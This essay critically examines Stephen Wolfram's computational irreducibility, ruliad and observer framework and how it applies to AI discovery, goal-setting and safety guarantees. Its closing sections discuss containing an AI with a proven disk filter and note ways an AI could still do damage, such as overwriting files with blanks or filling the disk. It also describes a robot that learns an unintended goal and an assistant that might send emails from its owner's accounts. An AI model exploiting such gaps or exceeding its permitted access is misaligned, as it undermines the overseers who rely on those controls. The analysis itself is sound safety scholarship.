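# Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility and ruliad framework applied to AI

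## The four ideas: irreducibility, computational equivalence, the ruliad and observers

Stephen Wolfram is a physicist and the founder of Wolfram Research, which makes Mathematica and the Wolfram Language. Since the early 1980s he has studied how very simple programs behave, and he has built a general account of computation from that work. He applies it to physics, mathematics and, more recently, artificial intelligence. He uses it to draw conclusions about what AI can discover, who must set its goals, whether anyone can guarantee its safety and whether one AI could dominate. The account rests on four ideas: computational irreducibility, the principle of computational equivalence, the ruliad and the observer.

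Wolfram gave a compact version of these ideas at TED AI, a conference in San Francisco, on 17 October 2023. *How to Think Computationally about AI, the Universe and Everything* (Wolfram, 2023) starts with computation as a way of formalising the world, a successor to language, mathematics and logic. He then describes physics as simple rules rewriting a network of discrete "atoms of space", with the familiar laws emerging for observers inside it. He uses irreducibility to explain why one has to run such rules to learn what they do. He introduces the ruliad to answer the question of which rule the universe runs, and his answer is that it runs all of them. He turns to AI after this. He argues that AIs left alone would mostly do things people do not care about, so people need a way to state what they want. He recommends computational language, his term for a language, such as his own, that describes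 things in the world in a form a computer can run. He poses a dilemma between the power of AIs and their predictability, and closes with humans choosing the goals that automation carries out. Because the physics comes first, a listener could easily conclude that his claims about AI depend on it.

### Two rules, one with a shortcut

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells updated in steps by a simple rule, which sets each cell's new value based on nearby cells. In the simplest kind, the grid is a single row, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and Wolfram numbered them.

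Under Rule 90 a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two. Under Rule 30 the new cell is left XOR (centre OR right). Starting each from one black cell gives these rows:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 | Centre cell of Rule 30 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 | 1 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 | 0 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 | 1 |
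| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 | 1 |

Rule 30 computes the centre cell at step 2 from the three cells above it, which are all black (1). Centre OR right gives 1, and XORing that with the left cell gives 0, so the new cell is white.

Rule 90 has a shortcut because its black cells are the odd entries of Pascal's triangle, spread out with gaps. The cell at step t, x places right of centre, is black exactly when t + x is even and the binomial coefficient "t choose k" is odd, with k = (t + x)/2. The coefficient is odd when every binary digit that is 1 in k is also 1 in t, so we can check this without computing it. At step 1,000, the cell 24 places to the right has k = 512, whose only 1 falls where 1,000 also has a 1, so the cell is black. This check compares ten binary digits, whereas running the automaton to that step takes about a million cell updates. The centre cell is easier still to predict.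 It stays white after the start because "2m choose m" is even for every m above zero.

Nobody has found anything like this for the centre column of Rule 30, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continues to look random. Mathematica used Rule 30 to generate random integers for many years. Wolfram (2019) opened the problem to the public in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest* lists the three questions, each worth $10,000. They ask whether the column stays non-periodic for ever, whether black and white occur equally often on average, and whether computing the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. All three were open in October 2026, when the amateur project page Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30* reviewed them, and no solution had appeared by early December.

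Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, made some progress on the first by proving that no column can settle into permanent white or permanent black, from this start or any other with finitely many black cells. Under Rule 90, a start with just two black cells, one on each side of a white centre, keeps the centre white for ever, whereas under Rule 30 the same start turns the centre black at step 3. It remains open whether the centre column could end up alternating with period two or repeating with any longer period.

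The third question concerns irreducibility, but even a "yes" would leave room for a large shortcut. Simulating Rule 30 to step n takes about n² cell updates. If every method were proved to need at least n computational steps, a shortcut could still reach step one million with a million updates instead of a trillion.

### Pockets of reducibility

Some parts of Rule 30's pattern are predictable. Each diagonal parallel to the right-hand edge repeats, and Nersissian (2026) gives formulas for these diagonals in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*. On the eighth diagonal, for example, the cell at step n is the XOR of three binomial coefficients modulo 2 (n + 10 choose 14, n + 1 choose 9, and n choose 16), and the values repeat every 32 steps. This repetition is a pocket of reducibility, meaning a feature of an irreducible process (if Rule 30 is one) that a shortcut can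 predict.

The pocket does not reach the centre column. At step n the centre cell lies on diagonal n + 1, and Nersissian proves that the periods grow without limit as the diagonals go deeper. The 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. Finding the formula for a deep diagonal also takes work, and a short formula does not reduce that work.

In *Observer Theory*, Wolfram holds that every irreducible process contains pockets of reducibility, and he takes this as a guarantee that science can always make some progress. The guarantee is limited, because what is predictable may not be what anyone wanted to know.

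### What a proof of irreducibility would have to show

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with substantially less computation than running the process itself. Loosely put, one can reach the nth state only by passing through all the earlier ones. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) explain that this loose version is too strict, because a program might pass through slightly altered copies of the earlier states and correct the last one at the end. Such a program would technically avoid the original path without saving any computation.

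So their definition requires a program to follow approximately the same path as the process. A process is irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for all n, also produces along the way, in order, data from which a second program can recover each earlier state with little computation. They prove that no program can then reach the nth state faster than simulation does. The definition has to cover programs that work for all n, because for any single n the fastest program just prints the answer.

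They could not supply an automaton that meets the definition. They sort the 256 rules by how much computation it takes to simulate them and how much it takes to compute the nth row directly. For Rule 90, the computation grows as n² for simulation and as n for the direct method. They see no direct method for Rule 30 or Rule 110, and they leave open whether the irreducible class has any members. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still counted Rule 110 as an unproven candidate. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that irreducibility depends on how one represents a problem.

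The case for irreducibility in Rule 30 therefore rests on people having failed to find a shortcut for about forty years. This is real evidence, of the kind that much of cryptography relies on, but it is far too weak to justify Wolfram's confidence in his talk, where he presents irreducibility as already shown.

### Computational equivalence

A system is computationally universal if, given a suitable input, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. According to Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence, almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations, because they reach universality and no process can go beyond it.

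The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2002) examined the principle in *Book Review*, his review of Wolfram's 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. The standard view had long been that all reasonable models of computing can compute the same functions. According to Aaronson, Wolfram adds that universality is common in nature and that it arises without anyone engineering it in. This still seemed to him like the conventional wisdom of his field.

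The best evidence for the principle of computational equivalence is a handful of tiny systems that have been proved universal. Matthew Cook, then working for Wolfram, proved it for Rule 110. Alex Smith, a 20-year-old, proved it for a Turing machine (a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with two states and three colours. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize* presents Smith's result as new evidence for the principle. According to Scientific American's *A New Kind of Science Author Pays Brainy Undergrad $25,000*, Wolfram Research had an employee and two paid consultants check the details, and an eight-person prize committee also looked at the proof. But the principle's "almost all" includes systems nobody has examined, and it remains a conjecture. Rule 30 is a test case, and *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) works towards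 a still-unproved conjecture about what it can compute.

Wolfram derives irreducibility from equivalence. To predict a system faster than it runs, a predictor would have to be computationally more sophisticated than the system. If equivalence holds, no predictor is, so Wolfram concludes that irreducibility is widespread.

The first step is flawed because it infers how fast a system computes from what it can compute, and universality concerns only what it can compute. In a related theorem, Zwirn and Delahaye show that no one can speed up a universal Turing machine, taken over all its inputs, by more than roughly a squared-logarithm factor. A greater speedup would also speed up every slow computation the machine simulates, and some of those provably cannot be sped up. The theorem rules out a general shortcut but not a shortcut for a particular run, and universal systems have some trivially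 predictable runs. For example, Rule 110 started from an all-white row stays white forever.

Aaronson gives a subtler example, the problem of deciding whether some starting row of an acceptable kind leads to a given final row of n cells under Rule 110 after a given number of steps. This could be very hard because Rule 110 is universal. But each row has exactly one successor, so a randomly chosen final row has on average one ancestor at any given number of steps back. For nearly all final rows, you can trace the few ancestors and check whether any of them is acceptable, so hard instances may exist but be rare.

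The same distinction means that computationally equivalent systems need not be equally capable in practice. To check whether a string reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the string's length, while a machine with two tapes needs a number proportional to the length. For a million symbols, that is roughly a trillion steps against a million, even though the two machines can compute exactly the same things. When Aaronson wrote, the known simulation of a Turing machine by Rule 110 was exponentially slow. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods reduced the slowdown to a polynomial in 2006. Reasonable models of computing differ in speed by at most a polynomial, as Wolfram can fairly answer, but a polynomial gap can still decide which machine finishes first. On the same machine, a good algorithm can beat a bad one by far more than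 that.

### The ruliad

In *The Concept of the Ruliad*, Wolfram builds up to the ruliad through a small example with strings of letters. An A can become AB, and a BB can become A. The example starts with A. At first only the first rule applies, and it gives AB, then ABB. Both rules apply to ABB, where expanding the A gives ABBB and replacing the BB gives AA.

The two histories merge at the next step because they reach the same strings. From ABBB, replacing the first BB gives AAB and replacing the second gives ABA. From AA, expanding the first A gives ABA and expanding the second gives AAB. Wolfram calls the graph of all such histories a multiway system. He uses "entangled" to refer to the merging of histories. Without merging, every history would stay separate and the graph would be a tree.

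Wolfram defines the ruliad as the result of applying every possible rule, in every possible way, to every possible starting state for infinitely many steps, and merging any states that are identical. He calls a slice of the ruliad at one moment rulial space, in which nearby positions correspond to similar rules. He also locates minds in this space, with minds that describe the world in similar ways close together.

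This definition may not pick out a single object, because "every possible rule" seems to depend on whether the rules act on strings, Turing machines or networks. Wolfram argues that the choice makes no difference in the end, citing the principle of computational equivalence. That principle is a conjecture, so the uniqueness of the ruliad rests on a conjecture too. He also writes that the technical details are at a very early stage. *Ruliology* (Rickles, Elshatlawy and Arsiwalla, 2023) is sympathetic to the enterprise, and two of its authors list Wolfram Research as an affiliation, but it also calls the enterprise "unorthodox".

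The other worry is that the ruliad contains every computation and so excludes nothing, which means no prediction follows from it alone. Wolfram more or less agrees. He notes that in a finite approximation every state eventually connects to every other, which looks trivial from outside, but he replies that nobody sees the ruliad from outside. Anything specific therefore has to come from the observer. Shelton (2026) turns this dependence into an objection in *Wolfram's Ruliad Needs an Observer It Cannot Contain*.

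### Observers, and the argument about physics

When a gas pushes on a piston, vast numbers of molecules strike it in different ways, but the piston responds to a single quantity, the pressure. The forces holding the piston together are much stronger than any one impact, so it moves as a unit and the details of individual impacts don't affect its overall motion. Countless arrangements of molecules therefore produce the same pressure.

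Wolfram generalises from this to describe an observer as a part of the world whose internal state responds to what is outside, with many outside states leading to the same internal state. An observer must also process what it takes in, as a mind does and a piston does not. He ascribes two traits to human observers. We are computationally bounded, meaning we do very little computation compared with what goes on around us. We also believe that we persist through time, although in his physics we consist of different atoms of space at every moment.

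His boldest claim is that known physics follows from these two traits. In the talk, he says that what such observers perceive *necessarily* obeys general relativity, quantum mechanics and the Second Law of thermodynamics. *Observer Theory* says only that "we seem to be able to derive" them. The reasoning is easiest to see for the Second Law, the tendency of ordered arrangements to become disordered. If molecules start in one corner of a box, Wolfram argues, their motion is computationally irreducible, so a bounded observer cannot follow it and sees the outcome as random.

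Quantum mechanics has been the harder test. In 2002 Wolfram proposed that a deterministic network underlies it. Aaronson tested the proposal with a game in which two players who cannot communicate each receive a random bit and reply with a bit. They win if their replies differ when both received a 1 and match otherwise. With any plan agreed in advance, they win at most 75 percent of the time, but if they share a pair of entangled particles, they can win about 80 percent.

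Wolfram had suggested hidden "threads" in the network that join distant particles to account for such correlations. He also wanted the order of updates never to affect the outcome, and no observer's frame of reference to be special. Aaronson showed that these requirements conflict. Whichever player's side the network updates first, that player's reply cannot depend on the other player's bit. If the order makes no difference, neither reply can depend on the other player's bit, and the players can again win at most 75 percent of the time.

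Todd Rowland, an employee of Wolfram's, suggested in reply that one update could span a thread and cover both measurements, so that neither came first. Aaronson answered that observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Some would see a single update in two places as one event and others would see it as two, which makes some frames special. He kept the objection in his doctoral thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* (2004).

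The argument does not carry over directly to Wolfram's present model, because it assumes that each update acts on one definite network. The 2002 version excluded branching histories, but the Physics Project, which Wolfram announced in April 2020, lets every possible update happen. It treats quantum mechanics as what a branching mind perceives of a branching universe. Aaronson had pointed to a similar way around the argument, a state spread over many networks. The open question is then whether the branches yield the right probabilities, such as the 80 percent in the game. Wolfram claims only tentatively that the laws of quantum mechanics "seem to just be a direct translation" of the laws of spacetime into the space of branches. The talk mentions one possible experimental sign, that the dimension of space may not be exactly 3, but reports no measurement of it.

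### What the arguments about AI need

Very little of what Wolfram says about AI depends on who is right about the physics. His argument that AI safety can't be guaranteed requires irreducibility to hold for AI systems and for the particular behaviours people worry about, not just for most processes. He relies on computational equivalence to argue that no single AI would dominate, and the objection about speed applies fully to that argument.

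Wolfram's argument about goals uses the ruliad mainly to show how many possible computations there are and how few of them anyone cares about. One can accept this from the ordinary theory of computation without believing that the universe is a sample of the ruliad. Wolfram also needs the first trait from his theory of observers, limited computing power, which any AI running on real hardware shares with us. The belief in one's own persistence matters little outside his derivation of physics.

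## What AI can discover, and who sets its goals

Wolfram thinks that neural networks do only shallow computation, that irreducibility limits what AI can discover, and that people have to set its goals. He formed the first two views by studying systems from 2023 and 2024, which current models have since surpassed.

### How deeply a neural network computes

A large language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Wolfram described how ChatGPT did this with 175 billion numerical weights in about 400 layers in the Wolfram Institute's *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (February 2023). Numbers pass through the layers in order, using each artificial neuron once per token, and nothing loops back. A single pass therefore always stops after the same number of layers, whereas a Turing machine can rework the same data as often as a problem requires. Wolfram concludes that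 a single pass is too shallow to show irreducibility.

He illustrated the weakness by training small transformers, the type of network inside ChatGPT, on sequences of balanced brackets. A network with 400,000 weights was trained on about 10 million examples and handled short sequences well, but it failed on long runs of opening brackets. Given one sequence that was already balanced, it assigned a 15 percent probability to another closing bracket, which is always wrong. A person can solve the task by counting up for each opening bracket and down for each closing one.

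Wolfram concluded that writing essays must take less computation than people had thought, because a computationally shallow language model can do it. He also proposed a trade-off between capability and trainability. Training works by finding regularities, so a system that does more irreducible computation should be harder to train.

ChatGPT does have one loop, because it reads its own output before choosing the next token. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) concedes that this loop could in principle make a large enough version capable of universal computation, though it would have to write out the successive states of a Turing machine's tape at enormous length. He thought ChatGPT almost never did computation that deep in practice.

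Reasoning models now use this loop routinely, writing thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Each token can depend on all the earlier ones, so at 400 layers per token, 10,000 tokens allow a chain of four million sequential layers. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, from May 2025, Wolfram still calls the loop "limited", in brains as well as in language models. A model can indeed read only so much text at once, but a laptop's memory is also finite, and people don't usually call its computation shallow for that reason.

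The remaining difference is efficiency. To reach step 1,000 of Rule 30 by writing out every row, a model would have to write about a million cells, whereas a ten-line program takes well under a second. Models therefore write programs and run them. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), Wolfram says that language models, like people, can't run code in their heads but can call on an outside tool that does. He recommends his own company's technology as the best such tool, though he has a commercial interest in doing so. A model with any ordinary programming language can do whatever computation its computer has the time and memory for. Wolfram's claim still fairly describes one pass through a network, but it is a poor guide to what a 2026 AI system can do.

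The trade-off with trainability has weakened too. Developers train reasoning models partly by letting them work on a problem at length and rewarding correct answers. They only have to run the model and check its answer, without predicting the steps in between, so computationally irreducible steps don't by themselves prevent training.

### What the 2024 experiments found

In *Can AI Solve Science?* (March 2024), Wolfram answered the title question "inevitably and firmly no". To solve all of science, an AI would have to work out what every system does, and for irreducible systems it could only do this by simulating each step. It can find pockets of reducibility, including ones people have missed, but never all of them.

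If irreducibility is as common as Wolfram thinks, this is right, but it applies to human scientists just as much. It gives no reason to expect that people will discover things that AI can't. For that he needs a claim about neural networks in particular, and he supported it with experiments on small networks, using the methods of early 2024:

| Task | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extend a smooth oscillating curve | A very simple network, then larger ones | Reproduced the training data fairly well but failed to predict what came next |
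| Predict the lower half of a cellular automaton's pattern from the upper half | 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters, trained on 32 million examples | Right where the pattern was simple, only roughly right where it was complicated |
| Reduce pictures of an automaton to two numbers and rebuild them | A small encoder and decoder, trained on 10 million pictures | Very approximate |
| Predict the paths of three bodies attracting one another by gravity | A plain layered network | Decent on simple paths, worse on complicated ones |
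| Fill in the steps that turn the string A into BABA | A basic transformer | Correct for a while, then made errors near the end |

In the last task, an A can become BBB and a BB can become A. When the transformer wrote out whole sequences, it often produced invalid steps. Wolfram then had a network only estimate how far each string was from the target, while an ordinary program applied the rules and moved to the string with the shortest estimated distance. Every step was now valid, and the search reached BABA. He warns that in harder cases such a search could still move away from the target or reach a dead end.

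Wolfram takes the networks' failure on the three-body problem as further evidence that the motion is irreducible. Their failure on the oscillating curve undermines this inference, because that was a sine curve, and a formula gives any later point on it immediately. Bracket matching is just as easy for a program that counts. So a network may fail because the process is irreducible, or because the network is badly suited to a simple process. Wolfram says that training on whole families of functions would surely fix the failure on the sine curve, which means it came from the training.

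Wolfram presents the results as provisional. The automaton network improved in sudden jumps during training, and he couldn't rule out further jumps. He says better engineering could dramatically improve the experiments and conceivably change his "big-picture" conclusions.

Wolfram had to explain AI's obvious success at protein folding. Nobody had found a practical way to compute a protein's shape from basic physics, but neural networks often predict it well. He suspects this is partly because people judge the predictions by features that matter to them, such as the general shape, and networks built somewhat like brains are good at predicting such features. He also accepts that the networks have probably found regularities nobody knew about. This second explanation seems more important, because he checks the predictions against experimental measurements, which don't depend on what people find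 significant. The agreement was good for simple proteins and often much worse for complicated ones.

In the essay, Wolfram also offers an explanation of why training works. He looked for a cellular automaton whose pattern dies out after exactly 50 steps. His program started from a random rule, tried changing single entries, and kept whichever version came closest to 50. A rule with three colours has 27 entries, and only one of the searches he plotted succeeded. The others got stuck at rules they could not improve. A rule with four colours has 64 entries, and more of the searches succeeded, because each extra entry is another place where a change might improve the rule.

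A neural network has millions or billions of weights to adjust, so gradual training is much less likely to get stuck. Wolfram thinks irreducibility stops a network from predicting everything but also helps people train it. In his view, it makes the landscape of possible rules random enough that some improvement is usually within reach.

### AI minds in rulial space

Wolfram places similar minds close together in rulial space, with animal minds further from ours than other people's. An AI could in principle be anywhere in this space, but AIs trained to do human things are close to us. Others might carry out computations that people today would find pointless but that aliens or our descendants might not.

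In *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* (July 2023), Wolfram argues that human language covers only a tiny fraction of possible concepts. He used an image generator that turns a description into a point in a 2,304-dimensional space and then draws a picture from that point. He started from "a cat in a party hat" and moved away in various directions. Pictures near the start still showed cats, and he calls this region "cat island". Further out, the cats became distorted and then disappeared, leaving textures and half-familiar shapes that no word describes. He calls this area "interconcept space", and he estimates that each island takes up about one part in 10⁶⁰⁰ of the whole space.

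Wolfram also altered the generator, which has 391 modules and nearly a billion weights. Setting all the weights in one module to zero sometimes changed only the cat's expression and sometimes produced only noise. He treats each altered network as a simple alien mind.

The fraction is tiny mostly because the space has so many dimensions, so it is less informative than it looks. A region half as wide as the whole space in each of 2,000 dimensions fills only 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of it. Another generator, with different coordinates, would give a different fraction.

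This problem is more serious in rulial space, because there is no agreed way to measure distance in it. Wolfram wants to know whether a concept stays the same when it passes from one mind to another. He admits that he has no perfect proxy for this, so he considers whether people can still recognise the cat. Until there is an agreed measure, saying that an AI is far from us in rulial space adds nothing to saying that we don't understand it.

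The experiment is also weak evidence of what an AI would do if people left it alone. Wolfram chose points at random or damaged the network, and neither is much like a capable system working on a task. Even the unnamed pictures were full of human figures, because the generator had learned from billions of images people had put on the web.

Wolfram's essay on bigger brains describes in more detail what a more capable mind might be like. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, and he treats each as a concept that captures some pocket of reducibility. A bigger brain could have more concepts and more working memory, and so build further abstractions on top of ours. He describes such a brain as filling a larger region of rulial space. It could presumably give us a simplified account of its thoughts, but we might recognise only fragments, as a dog might recognise only a familiar command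 in a discussion of philosophy.

Greater capacity doesn't determine which of infinitely many directions such a mind should explore. Wolfram thinks our own sense of purpose comes largely from the accidents of our history. If we removed the requirement that a language model produce the next token, he says, the network would be doing computation for no obvious purpose.

### Where goals come from

Wolfram has held for years that people must supply the goals. In Edge's *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, he says that machines can work out how to achieve a goal, but that there is no way to automate inventing one. His 2023 essay on jobs and human history explains why. A computer follows rules, but those rules don't make any one of the endless possible computations more worthwhile than another. People get their goals from biological evolution and their culture. A purely digital AI takes no part in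 that history, so its goals have to come from outside.

Wolfram allows for exceptions. An artificial human that moved around and was mortal could share in our history. A future "civilization of AIs" could form its own history, although he doubts we could still describe what it did in terms of goals we recognise.

Wolfram is right that computation alone doesn't rank outcomes. But training, which is also outside the system, can give an AI a goal that nobody chose. Suppose developers reward a delivery robot for reaching a depot that always stands at the north end of the site. The robot may learn to go north instead of learning to find the depot. If it does, and someone moves the depot, the robot will drive past it to the northern fence. Wolfram himself says that an AI given examples has to extrapolate from them in ways we can't predict, which explains the robot's behavior.

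Wolfram (2017), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, explains that we can describe any machine or brain either as following rules or as pursuing goals, and that we prefer goals when they give the simpler description. "It tries to go north" is far simpler than a list of the robot's weights, so by this standard the robot has a goal, and nobody gave it that goal on purpose. This makes it hard for him to argue that the robot has no goal and is only following its rules.

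The narrower claim that only people can decide what people want still holds, and Wolfram says it is true "almost by definition". This doesn't ensure that AI systems will pursue what people decide on, and how dangerous a mismatch might be is a separate question.

### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a good place to test these claims, because a proof is either correct or not and mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026), by July 2026 AI systems were producing proofs and had solved a few problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

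In *What’s the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (28 September), Wolfram (2026) wrote that he was getting impatient with suggestions that people could hand mathematical research over to AI. He had heard similar talk in 1988, when Mathematica appeared. The software did take over symbolic integration, and mathematicians moved on to more advanced work. He finds AI most useful for searching and combining what is already known, since a person may have read hundreds of papers and a model has in effect read millions. But he thinks great mathematics is defined above all by the choice of questions, which human imagination guides.

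Eight days later OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

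These results count against what Wolfram expected in 2024. Two and a half years later, AI was solving research problems outright, but he had expected irreducibility to make it "hard for AI to help too much" at the frontier of research. He pictured finding a proof as searching a branching network of possible steps, like the one containing the route from A to BABA but vastly larger. He thought AI might help mathematicians at the higher level where they think, but mainly by helping them write code.

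These results don't contradict irreducibility, which never implied that any particular problem was out of reach. If a model can find a proof, finding it didn't require an exhaustive search. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put the number of problems the model received at about 4,000, so it solved or advanced roughly 9 percent of them. The rest may include some irreducibly hard problems, or they may just need a better model, and nobody can tell which from the failures. The 2024 argument is therefore a poor guide to what AI will discover next.

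Wolfram's September claim is about choosing problems, and the autumn's results hardly test it because OpenAI's model was given its problems, mostly in a single prompt each. Solving a hard problem does involve asking smaller questions, such as which intermediate result to try to prove, and the model had to settle many of those without help. Wolfram can reply that such questions only serve a goal that somebody else has set.

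Could an AI choose the larger questions as well? Wolfram argued in 2024 that there is "no abstract notion of 'interestingness'" for a machine to discover, because things become interesting through the choices a civilisation makes. But one of his own examples shows that at least some of what mathematicians find interesting follows a rule. He listed the theorems of basic logic from the simplest upwards and marked each one that doesn't follow from those before it. The marked theorems were almost exactly the ones that textbooks name. A program can apply that test without any information about human history. Wolfram presents the example as a special case, and it may not extend beyond basic logic.

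He also objects that a network trained on existing papers will look for "more of the same". But human mathematicians learn from the same papers, and he doesn't explain why they can depart from them when a machine can't. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, the mathematician Ken Ono says he doubts he could ask a question that AI couldn't place in a particular area of mathematics. Placing a question in an area is easier than thinking of a good one, but it is part of the same skill.

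Some of the disagreement is about what mathematics is for. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that theorems and proofs were always by-products of mathematical work and that its real product is human understanding. On that view, people would still have a reason to do mathematics even if AI asked better questions. That is a good reason to value human mathematics, but it doesn't support Wolfram's claim about where the questions must come from. To test Wolfram's claim, someone would have to let an AI pose its own problems, mix them with problems posed by people, and see which ones mathematicians chose to work on without knowing who or what had posed them.

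## Whether irreducibility rules out a guarantee that AI is safe

People who set an AI's goals would also like to be sure that it will never do certain things. Wolfram thinks nobody can give them that assurance about a powerful AI. He made the argument in his March 2023 essay on jobs and human history, which Wolfram reissued as an ebook in summer 2026. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI that uses the full power of computation performs irreducible computations.
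2. Nobody can foresee what an irreducible computation will do without going through its steps.
3. To guarantee that an AI will never do anything bad, people have to foresee what it will do.
4. So people can give a guarantee only if they keep the AI away from irreducible computation, which makes it less capable.

In his TED AI talk, Wolfram described a choice between letting AIs reach their full computational potential, which means people won't be able to predict what they do, and constraining them to be predictable, which limits what they can do for people. He called this a "great societal dilemma".

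### Irreducible computation and foresight

The first premise is plausible for any AI that can run code. Such an AI can run Rule 30, and if Rule 30 is irreducible, so is that part of the AI's work. Wolfram thinks neural networks themselves compute only shallowly, so on his account most of the irreducibility must come from the programs an AI runs and from the world it acts in. But if an AI used Rule 30 to shuffle cards, nobody could predict the shuffles, yet they might have no effect on whether it ever deletes a file.

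The second premise rules out a shortcut for finding out what an AI will do, but it still allows a trial run. Suppose an AI needs an hour to work out how to reorganise a company's files. The company can run it on a copy of the files, read the result, and then decide whether to go ahead. The trial takes an hour and some computing, but the company learns the outcome before any real file changes.

Rehearsal fails when the copy leaves something out. An AI that talks to customers will meet questions nobody thought of, and the company can't include copies of its customers in the rehearsal. Wolfram's argument covers this case because it applies if either the AI or its environment is irreducible.

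A guarantee has to cover every possible input and any length of running time, so no number of test runs can provide one. This obstacle is separate from irreducibility, which concerns how fast anyone can work out what a system does at a particular step. Wolfram conflates the two when he treats the halting problem as a form of irreducibility.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. If one could, someone could use it to write a second program that reads the text of any program, checks whether that program stops when run on its own text, and does the opposite. The second program, when run on its own text, would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction.

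Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, and some but not all programs have it, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

"Never outputs a delete command" is such a property. Given any program and input, we can write a new program that runs the old one on that input with its output suppressed, and outputs a delete command if and only if the old one stops. A perfect checker for delete commands would therefore solve the halting problem.

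Both theorems are about a checker that has to be right about every program. Engineers can instead use a checker that returns either "safe" or "don't know", and is always right when it returns "safe". They can then simplify their program until it passes. Rice's theorem implies that any such checker will return "don't know" for some safe programs. This makes engineering harder, but engineers can still build one program and prove something about it.

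### A filter with a proved property

Suppose an AI can reach a disk only through a short filter program. The filter passes commands to read a file or to create a file under an unused name, and it drops everything else. Neither permitted command changes an existing file, so by induction the original files stay intact however many commands the AI sends. The proof holds whatever the AI computes, whether it is running Rule 30, simulating a universal Turing machine or trying to erase the disk.

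So people can guarantee something about an AI without foreseeing what it will do. The AI behind the filter can still compute anything, but it is no longer allowed to do certain things with the results. This differs from the tradeoff Wolfram describes. He writes that the only way to avoid surprises systematically is to make the system reducible, which means giving up the full power of computation.

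The proof assumes that the AI has no other route to the disk, that the filter runs as written and that nobody switches it off. The designers also have to choose the right commands to block. A filter that blocked only "delete" would let the AI overwrite every file with blanks. Even the stricter filter, which also blocks overwriting, lets the AI fill the disk with new files until other programs stop working.

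Wolfram accepts that an irreducible system may have "particular computationally reducible features one can be sure about", and the filter provides one of these pockets of reducibility. But he argues that the effects of the permitted actions remain unpredictable. An AI that can only create files might write a report that gives the wrong dose of a drug, and a doctor might follow it.

Wolfram gives his own example in *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm*, a 2023 podcast interview by Walker. He had connected ChatGPT to his Wolfram Language and was thinking of letting it run any code it wrote directly on his computer. He decided this was probably a bad idea, because ChatGPT might log into his accounts and send emails. But if he stopped it from modifying any file, it couldn't do much of what he wanted it for.

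The trade-off is real, but there are options between the two extremes. *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, an August 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, quoted the exchange, and one commenter suggested object-capability security, in which a program can act only on things for which it holds a specific permission. Wolfram could let the model change one folder and give it no access to his email. The model could then do useful work there, and he could still be sure that it wouldn't send anything from his account.

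Wolfram also says in the essay that nobody can prove an AI will never do anything "crazy", for any "realistically nontrivial" definition of the word. If wiping someone's files counts as crazy, the filter is a counterexample. If the word covers only harms that depend on how the whole world responds, he is right, but he says nobody can prove this about people either.

### What the 2026 theorems prove

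Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, reaches a conclusion close to Wolfram's by way of Rice's theorem and related results. He treats alignment as a property of the function a program computes, and proves the following:

| What an algorithm would have to decide | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether any given program has the property | Impossible |
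| Whether one fixed, finite system has it | Possible, but impractically slow in the worst case |
| Whether it holds on all possible finite systems | Impossible |
| Whether any given program's next self-modification will leave its safe or unsafe status unchanged | Impossible, if the modification can make a safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions |

He illustrates the slowness with chess, which is finite but has far too many positions to check. His result about all finite systems is a reply to Melo and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that alignment becomes decidable if AIs run only on machines guaranteed to halt.

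He concludes from the result about self-modification that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can be certified as permanently safe, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a program is safe if it never outputs 7, and each self-modification adds 2 to every output. A program that always outputs 5 is safe now but unsafe after one modification. By his theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification will leave its safety status unchanged. But a program that starts by always outputting 0 will output 2 after one modification, then 4, then 6, and so on. It never stops changing, yet we can be certain that it will never output 7, because its outputs are always even.

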